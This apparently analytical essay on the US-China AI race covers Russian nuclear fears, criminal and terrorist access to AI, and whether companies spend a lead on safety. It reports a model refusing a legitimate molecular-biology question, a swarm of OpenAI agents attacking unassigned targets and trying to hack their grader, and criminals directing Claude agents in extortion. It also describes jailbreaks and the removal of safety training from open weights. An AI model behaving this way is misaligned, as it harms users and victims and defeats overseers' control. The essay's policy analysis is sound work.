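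The other reading is that Russia might act because it is weak. Its claim to be a great power rests heavily on its nuclear arsenal, one of the two largest in the world. If American or Chinese AI seemed likely to be able to find its submarines and mobile missiles, Russia could not build an equal system in response. It could add weapons, put its forces on higher alert, or try to sabotage the leading project, and it might feel that it had to act before its position got worse. Delaney's point that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI follows from the same weakness.

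How dangerous this is depends on what Russian leaders believe. In December 2024 Putin told a conference that "strong AI", able to outperform people in key activities, might appear soon (TASS's *Putin says 'strong AI' may appear soon*). Two years later he told the same conference that the newest models guaranteed nothing. If he believes the later statement, he has little reason to risk a war over a foreign data centre. But he was speaking to bankers and engineers whom he wanted to reassure, and a visible breakthrough could quickly change his mind.

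Russia is so far behind that the United States does not need to speed up to beat it, and speeding up would give Moscow less time to adapt. Better security at the laboratories would help against theft and sabotage at any pace of development. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 are bilateral, so Russia would need a separate arrangement to ask what was happening in a crisis. It might have an interest in one, and even in a Chinese-American slowdown, because its arsenal keeps its value as long as there is no breakthrough.

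## What terrorists and criminals could obtain

A terrorist group has almost no chance of building AGI before the leading companies do. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Doing that in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $5 billion, and they would draw more than 200 megawatts. Renting them at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $700 million, but a cloud company would surely notice a customer who wanted 160,000 chips. These costs cover one training run and exclude the experiments that lead up to it.

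Reaching an older level of ability costs much less. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch's index, although Moonshot probably used only about 1 per cent as much compute to train it. The same calculation puts the hardware needed at roughly 1,900 chips, worth $56 million. A rich group might find the money but would struggle to hire the researchers. The effort would also be wasted, because anyone can download Kimi K2.5 for free.

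Terrorists and criminals will therefore rely on a company's service, an open-weight model or stolen weights.

### Misusing a public service

The best evidence of real harm comes from ordinary crime. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) published case studies of people who had misused Claude. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes one in which criminals used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services.

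Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they organise the work of AI agents, rather than in technical skill.

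The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which cover December 2025 to August 2026, are more serious. Some involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then collected logins for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the criminals stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen keys can give criminals access to an AI service even when the provider carefully checks its customers' identities.

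The size of the effect is unclear from these reports. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, can describe only the misuse it detected, and has no comparison group of criminals working without AI. ShinyHunters was already carrying out large thefts without AI. Still, it is hard to see how one person or a small group could have done that much work in a day and a half without the agents, so AI is probably making some criminals considerably more productive.

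The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, and attempts to use Claude for weapons software and biological research. Anthropic says it shut these operations down. The attempts do not show that Claude's help would have been enough to hurt anyone.

Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It credits the models' safeguards, and it may be right, but the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three months when the period ended.

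A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and repair weaknesses, but these defences are far from perfect. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), several chatbots gave detailed and alarming answers to biosecurity experts who test them for AI companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the information was already public and did not enable real harm. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one company added safeguards after his test, but he thought they were insufficient.

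Stricter safeguards also block legitimate work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) put a question about analysing patient samples to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two Chinese open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist scored each answer at 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the older Claude Opus 5. The test used only one question and one judge, but it illustrates why researchers may turn to models with fewer restrictions.

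### How soon a model becomes downloadable

A group that cannot get past a company's safeguards can wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. In October 2025 it had put the average at three months.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measures the lag for each open-weight model. He counts the days from when a closed model first matched or beat its score, on one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index, to when the developer published its weights. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports his results up to December 2026, most of which are between two and six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days, DeepSeek's R1 130 days and Amazon's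 Ergo 175 days.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models lag further on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six).

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag in hacking ability of six to seven months in October 2026, close to the British estimate of four to seven months for the summer's models. A group would wait less time for a chatbot than for a model that can hack at an expert level.

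Running the downloaded model is fairly cheap. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. The largest open-weight models need a server, which a criminal can rent. In October 2026 Epoch's researchers used Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which a criminal could also download, to study security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but users had not yet received. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

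### Why nobody can undo a release

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by AISI, the British institute that helped to test Kimi K3, explains why releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer can monitor use, apply filters and ban users only while it controls access to the model. Once people have copies on their own machines, the developer cannot see what they do, fix a weakness in those copies or withdraw them. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often remove that training easily.

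Some Chinese open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone tampers with them. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not measure whether the answers were correct.

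UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards similarly did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. The tests did not cover biology.

The nonprofit SaferAI reported a worse result for GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The two evaluations may not conflict. CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, and many hacking tasks look the same whether a criminal or a security engineer asks for them.

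Moonshot tried a different safeguard with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing data on cyberattacks from the model's training data. This could last longer than a trained refusal, because a user cannot extract knowledge that the model never acquired. But a determined user could train the model on the missing material, and a model that is good at programming may work out some of it unaided. Removing the data could also make the model less useful to defenders.

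### Stolen weights

If someone stole a frontier model, a terrorist or criminal group could obtain it as soon as the thief did, without waiting for a comparable open-weight model.

Few groups could carry out such a theft themselves, since the leading laboratories design their security to stop most criminals. A leak is more plausible. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. A state that stole a better model might also guard its copy badly or pass it to an armed group it supported. The state would have a good reason not to share the model, because the group could use it against the state or cause an outbreak that spread there.

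Once a stolen model is on the internet, it is as hard to recall as one that a company released deliberately.

### Whether money and scientists are enough

Biological weapons are the main reason people worry about terrorists with AI, because a disease could spread far beyond where someone released it. Such attacks have been very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that the few people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise and resources. Amodei fears that AI will supply the expertise to "malicious (but otherwise average) people".

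Expertise and money have not guaranteed terrorists success. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had thousands of members, a fortune commonly estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, and laboratories staffed by trained scientists. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to attack people with biological weapons, but none of these attempts is known to have killed anyone. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands, though the attack might have killed far more.

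Aum's failures suggest that general scientific training is a poor substitute for the specific skills a group needs. They also suggest that AI could help such a group, since a good AI adviser might have noticed mistakes that the cult's scientists missed, and would not have informed the police, as a human expert might have.

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that help with some of the work is not enough, because many difficult steps must all succeed. If there are seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is about 0.8 per cent. If AI made one step certain, the chance would only double, to 1.6 per cent. If AI instead raised the chance at every step to 70 per cent, the overall chance would be about 8 per cent, roughly ten times the original figure. A small improvement could therefore matter much more if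 it applied to every step than if it applied only to planning.

The calculation treats each step as a single, independent attempt. But a patient group could try again after a failure, and people who are good at one step are more likely to be good at the next.

### The laboratory trial

The most informative experiment took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for the research group Active Site. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resembled steps in making a virus.

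Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before they failed. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

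An increase of 1.4 times at each of Olvera's seven steps would produce roughly the tenfold rise in the calculation above, but the trial gives little support for such compounding. The estimated increase for the whole core sequence was only 1.3 times, no larger than for a single task, although this figure is also very uncertain.

The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an AI-driven increase in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to set one up and obtain the materials.

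Researchers disagree about why AI helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and struggle to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same work. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the reassuring result from 2025 may already be out of date.

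*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is a poor safeguard. One result of the trial supports this argument, as more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded at growing cells, a task that experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But few novices completed the whole sequence, which suggests that learning one basic skill is far from enough to finish a project.

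### Studies on paper and on screen

AI helps novices much more with computer-based tasks than with hands-on work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28 per cent on a virology troubleshooting test, while experts without it scored 22 per cent. Recent models scored 55 to 61 per cent without a human user. Novices apparently lowered the scores, perhaps because they did not know what to ask or which answers to trust.

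People with a university education in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, since they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. The Active Site trial is therefore better evidence about lone amateurs than about well-funded groups with a few scientists, such as Aum Shinrikyo. Such groups are probably more dangerous than lone amateurs.

Even a large effect in the laboratory might not raise the risk of an attack in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts based on a hypothetical future version of the trial in which AI made success five times as likely. Forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Their answer is a judgement about something with few precedents, but it makes sense if most people who could already attack choose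 not to.

### The dispute over open weights

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that defenders need open models too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the 2026 incident involving OpenAI, and he says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated and that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities. He points out that hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

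Both of them have a point about software. An open model can find flaws for whoever runs it, but the defender then has to write a fix and get everyone to install it, as the Firefox experiment showed. Openness also has benefits that have little to do with security. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and rely on it not to change, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

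Developers who publish weights often appeal to marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what people can already obtain. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether novices could plan a biological attack better with Beam than with Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection treated it as only one piece of evidence in its risk assessment.

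Marginal risk is a sensible standard for a model that is no more capable than those already available. Withholding it would deprive legitimate users of some benefit and barely hinder a terrorist. But if each developer compares its model only with the last one released, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody judged acceptable. Small trials make this more likely, because they can easily miss a small increase.

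Governments have done little to settle the matter. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models leaves out open ones. Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, and Xi has endorsed open weights. Tang Jie of Z.ai wants to make the most advanced abilities available to as many people as possible.

### Faster progress and terrorists' access

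Suppose careful developers would build a model with some dangerous ability in January 2030, and an open-weight model would match it six months later. Terrorists could download the open-weight model in July 2030. If a race brought the first model forward to January 2028 and the lag stayed the same, they could download the open-weight model in July 2028. Defenders would still have six months to prepare using the first model, but two fewer years to prepare before it was built.

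Faster American progress in AI helps against terrorists only if it lengthens the lag before open-weight models match the leading American ones, and it might not. Some open-weight developers train their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, so faster American progress also speeds up theirs. If the lag stays at six months while progress doubles in speed, defenders have to deal with twice as many new abilities in the same time.

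Advocates of a lead reasonably reply that if American companies slowed down while Chinese ones kept publishing weights, a dangerous ability might reach defenders and attackers on the same day. AISI regards the lag between the best closed models and open ones as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed models can fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. This is a real benefit of being ahead and a reason to want a longer lag, but chip controls or better protection against copying could also lengthen the lag without bringing the first dangerous model closer.

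The preparation time helps only people who can use the model. An open-source security researcher said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that restricting the best American systems could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate attacks. Developers have to give enough defenders access to make a difference without also giving it to attackers.

Six months may be enough to repair much important software, but it is very little time to prepare for a new disease. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better AI could speed up research on vaccines and treatments, which is a reason to favour faster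 progress. But people still have to test and manufacture them, and governments can introduce checks on DNA orders without waiting for better AI.

Beating China to AGI would not by itself keep the technology from terrorists. American companies, including Amazon with Ergo, also publish model weights, and an American model can leak as easily as a Chinese one. If the United States won, it would still have to decide which models the public may download and persuade other countries to apply similar limits.

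## Whether a lead is spent on safety

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the United States to be far enough ahead that it can be careful. In the Armstrong model, the leader always uses its whole lead for safety. A real company can also use its lead to win customers or get further ahead, and a government can keep asking for a bigger lead. Most of the evidence about what companies and governments do with a lead comes from 2026, and much of it concerns Anthropic.

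### How much slowing a lead allows

In January 2026 Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was asking companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, then tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

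Under pacing, companies would go on training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
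2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects, which would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep that lead "as large as possible".

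A country that slows down to work on safety can gain only as much extra time as its lead before a rival catches up. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and halves its pace while China continues at full speed. China gains half a month every month and draws level after 14 months. In that time, American companies make progress that would have taken seven months at full speed, so they gain seven extra months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same seven months.

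Amodei wants a lead of more than seven months. He writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that he puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. He proposes widening the gap with tighter chip controls and better protection against theft. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks these measures could widen it over the next three to five years. But he expects dangerous swarms within about a year, so much of the extra lead might come too late to allow the caution he wants now.

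However, the limit may be too strict because it assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers would slow down too. They learn from American models, adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. It estimates that China would be about twice as far behind without this help.

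If China's pace fell by a quarter when America's fell by half, China would need 28 months to catch up instead of 14, and the United States would gain 14 months for safety work instead of seven. The quarter is an invented figure, but it shows how much the time gained depends on China copying American work. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer might use up none of it, because Chinese companies would also have to wait for them.

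Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards against copying have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, the American lead should grow. But Chinese progress would also depend less on American progress, so each month of American caution would shorten the lead by closer to a full month.

According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. On those figures, it could match the Chinese laboratory's speed with 29 per cent of its own compute, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack adds that rushing also causes delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

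This is a good reason to think that the United States has room for some caution. The argument depends on chip controls still working and on nobody stealing the models, as Parrack acknowledges. It also depends on American companies moving the compute to safety work, though each has American competitors that might not.

### How large a lead is enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should first tighten its controls on chips and distillation, and would then feel more comfortable about pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded from the policies on offer that the implicit one was "the larger, the better".

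Epoch's index has consistently shown China months behind, but people can still point to its other strengths, such as its engineers, its power stations or the number of companies using its free models. Qian thinks most of these are irrelevant to the frontier or badly understood, and that the underlying problem is anxiety more than capability. Unless people address that anxiety, she expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

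Amodei can answer part of this. His limit applies to a lead of any size, so a seven-month lead already allows some slowing. He has also asked for regulation now. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier. Regulators could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use. This proposal is hard to reconcile with using China as an excuse to avoid rules.

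His answer on when to start spending the lead is weaker. Every month of caution shrinks the lead, so a government that took "as large as possible" literally would never slow down. He could solve this by naming a minimum lead to keep in reserve. If the United States decided always to stay at least three months ahead, a seven-month lead would leave four months to spend.

The reserve would also have to specify what the lead is in, a question Bauschard presses. A country might be seven months ahead on a general index but behind in factory robots. Bauschard suggests looking for a difference that changes what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the victim cannot detect or recover from. A reserve defined that way would be harder to measure than one based on Epoch's index, but closer to what worries people about China.

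### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of capability before it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

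The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument concerns other frontier developers in general, so it would apply equally if every competitor were in California.

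The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that can automate research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic recommends that all developers of such AI make a strong argument that even people backed by the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Meeting that standard would probably require security at about RAND's fourth level. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects and detailed monitoring of its own AI development. It will commit to the stricter standard only when it is confident that other relevant developers are meeting it.

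People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In the LessWrong discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some commenters say the earlier approach always had escape clauses and relied mainly on influencing policy. Another commenter quotes an earlier description of such commitments, "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and finds it odd to read this as conditional on what others do. The unconditional reading seems more natural, because a promise to delay that lapses when competitors refuse to delay would do little in a race, which is when it matters most.

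OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

These clauses are reasonable for one company, since pausing alone might achieve little. But if every company makes its caution depend on everyone else's, each can wait for the others. This is the same trust dilemma, but between companies that share a government, so Washington could solve it by imposing the same rules on all of them, without Beijing's agreement.

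In autumn 2026 Sam Altman agreed with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down and said OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed pacing development, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted it, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. Musk's support was limited. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against misuse but do much less about loss of control, because a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

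### China as an objection to regulation

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim studied how technology companies have used the China theme in lobbying. Transformer published an article based on their April 2026 paper, written by one of them. They trace the theme through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and look at which policies the speakers wanted. Their examples go back well before ChatGPT:

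- In 2017 Altman sought billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later decided that the warning was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies.
- In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
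- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan. It cited the need to beat China in support of faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.

The examples show that companies find the argument useful for a wide range of requests, but not how often it changed a decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, but his main objection in the veto message was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Anthropic uses the same theme to argue for chip controls, while Nvidia uses it to argue against them.

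The federal government has used the race as an argument against state AI laws. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 discourages states from regulating AI as part of its bid to win the race. The same month, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, citing the race with adversaries as one reason. States kept legislating, and GovAI notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act built on the companies' own safety frameworks.

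Amodei opposed the 2025 attempt to block state laws. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the rules.

Legal scholars have challenged the idea that deregulation helps a country win. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri argues that countries which scrap safeguards for fear of each other all end up less safe. He thinks a technological lead lasts months, while the loss of oversight may be permanent. He also argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. His point about short leads is strong if rivals can copy quickly, but weaker if AI research starts to accelerate itself, because a few months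 might then matter a great deal.

Wang and Bequelin, in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, add that the United States would lose a race to the bottom, since China's government can order companies to share data and pursue national goals with little interference from courts. They expect accountability to help American companies, because hospitals and schools will adopt AI sooner if they can challenge its decisions and get compensation for mistakes. This is plausible for ordinary products but has little bearing on secret or internal models, which have no customers to reassure.

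### Self-interest and truth

A company can gain from a claim that is true. Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project looks false, as there is still no good evidence of one. Anthropic profits from its claim that chip controls slow China, but that claim has considerable support. OpenAI and Anthropic both had a commercial motive, so the motive does not help show which was right.

Critics make the same charge against pacing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect established companies from new ones, and points to financial and family ties between Anthropic and a funder of METR, one of the evaluators Amodei favours. The Brussels Times observes that a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while America was ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the danger of a race to the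 bottom but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it.

Self-interest is not grounds for choosing between racing and pacing, because it is present on both sides, but it does bear on who should decide. A company that profits from the result is a poor judge of how cautious the country can be, which is a reason to give that decision to a regulator. Amodei himself says that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

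People who claim that a rule would give China the lead seldom estimate how much time the United States would lose, though such an estimate can test the claim. Suppose a law delayed each new model by a month for testing, while work on the next one continued. Each American model would come out a month later, but the delays would not add up, so the law would use about one month of a seven-month lead. The loss would be smaller if companies already did some of the testing, or if the delay also left Chinese developers with less to copy. A ban on using AI in AI research would slow American developers far more, and the claim that it would give China the lead would deserve much more weight.

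Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, China is the real obstacle. If not, he opposes a pause for his other reasons, the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely.

### Signs of a lead being spent

A delayed release is the most visible sign that a company is spending its lead on safety, but how much it shows depends on the reason for the delay. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI lost time, and the halt shows that a leading company will sometimes hold back a finished product. But it followed months of incidents, so it is better evidence that OpenAI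 responds to visible problems than that it gives up time to prevent them.

Delaying a model's training is a stronger sign, because the company goes without the model as well as the sales. On 30 November Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new frontier models, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in its research. The wait probably slows research only slightly, since researchers can keep using the previous model.

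A six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China. But the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest American competitor, the same delay would use up almost half of that lead. Competition from other American companies may therefore limit a company's caution more than competition from China does. A rule that slowed all American companies together would prevent much of the lead over domestic competitors from being lost.

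Moving resources to safety work is another sign that a company is spending its lead on safety. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models. Some of this work protects the company's lead as well as the public, and staff are only part of the resources that safety work needs. The share of compute that a company gives to safety would be more informative, because the company would otherwise use that compute to get further ahead.

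Outsiders need a way to check such claims. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given evaluators some access, but Zvi says neither has given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect its intellectual property. An evaluator with that access could report whether a delayed model was really idle and how much compute the safety teams had received.

The clearest sign that a lead will be spent on safety would be a public statement by a government or company of how far ahead it thinks it is, by what measure, how much of the lead it would keep in reserve and what it would do with the rest. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is a start, but it does not include a reserve. Until a developer specifies one, outsiders cannot tell whether it is saving its lead for a dangerous moment or does not intend to spend it.
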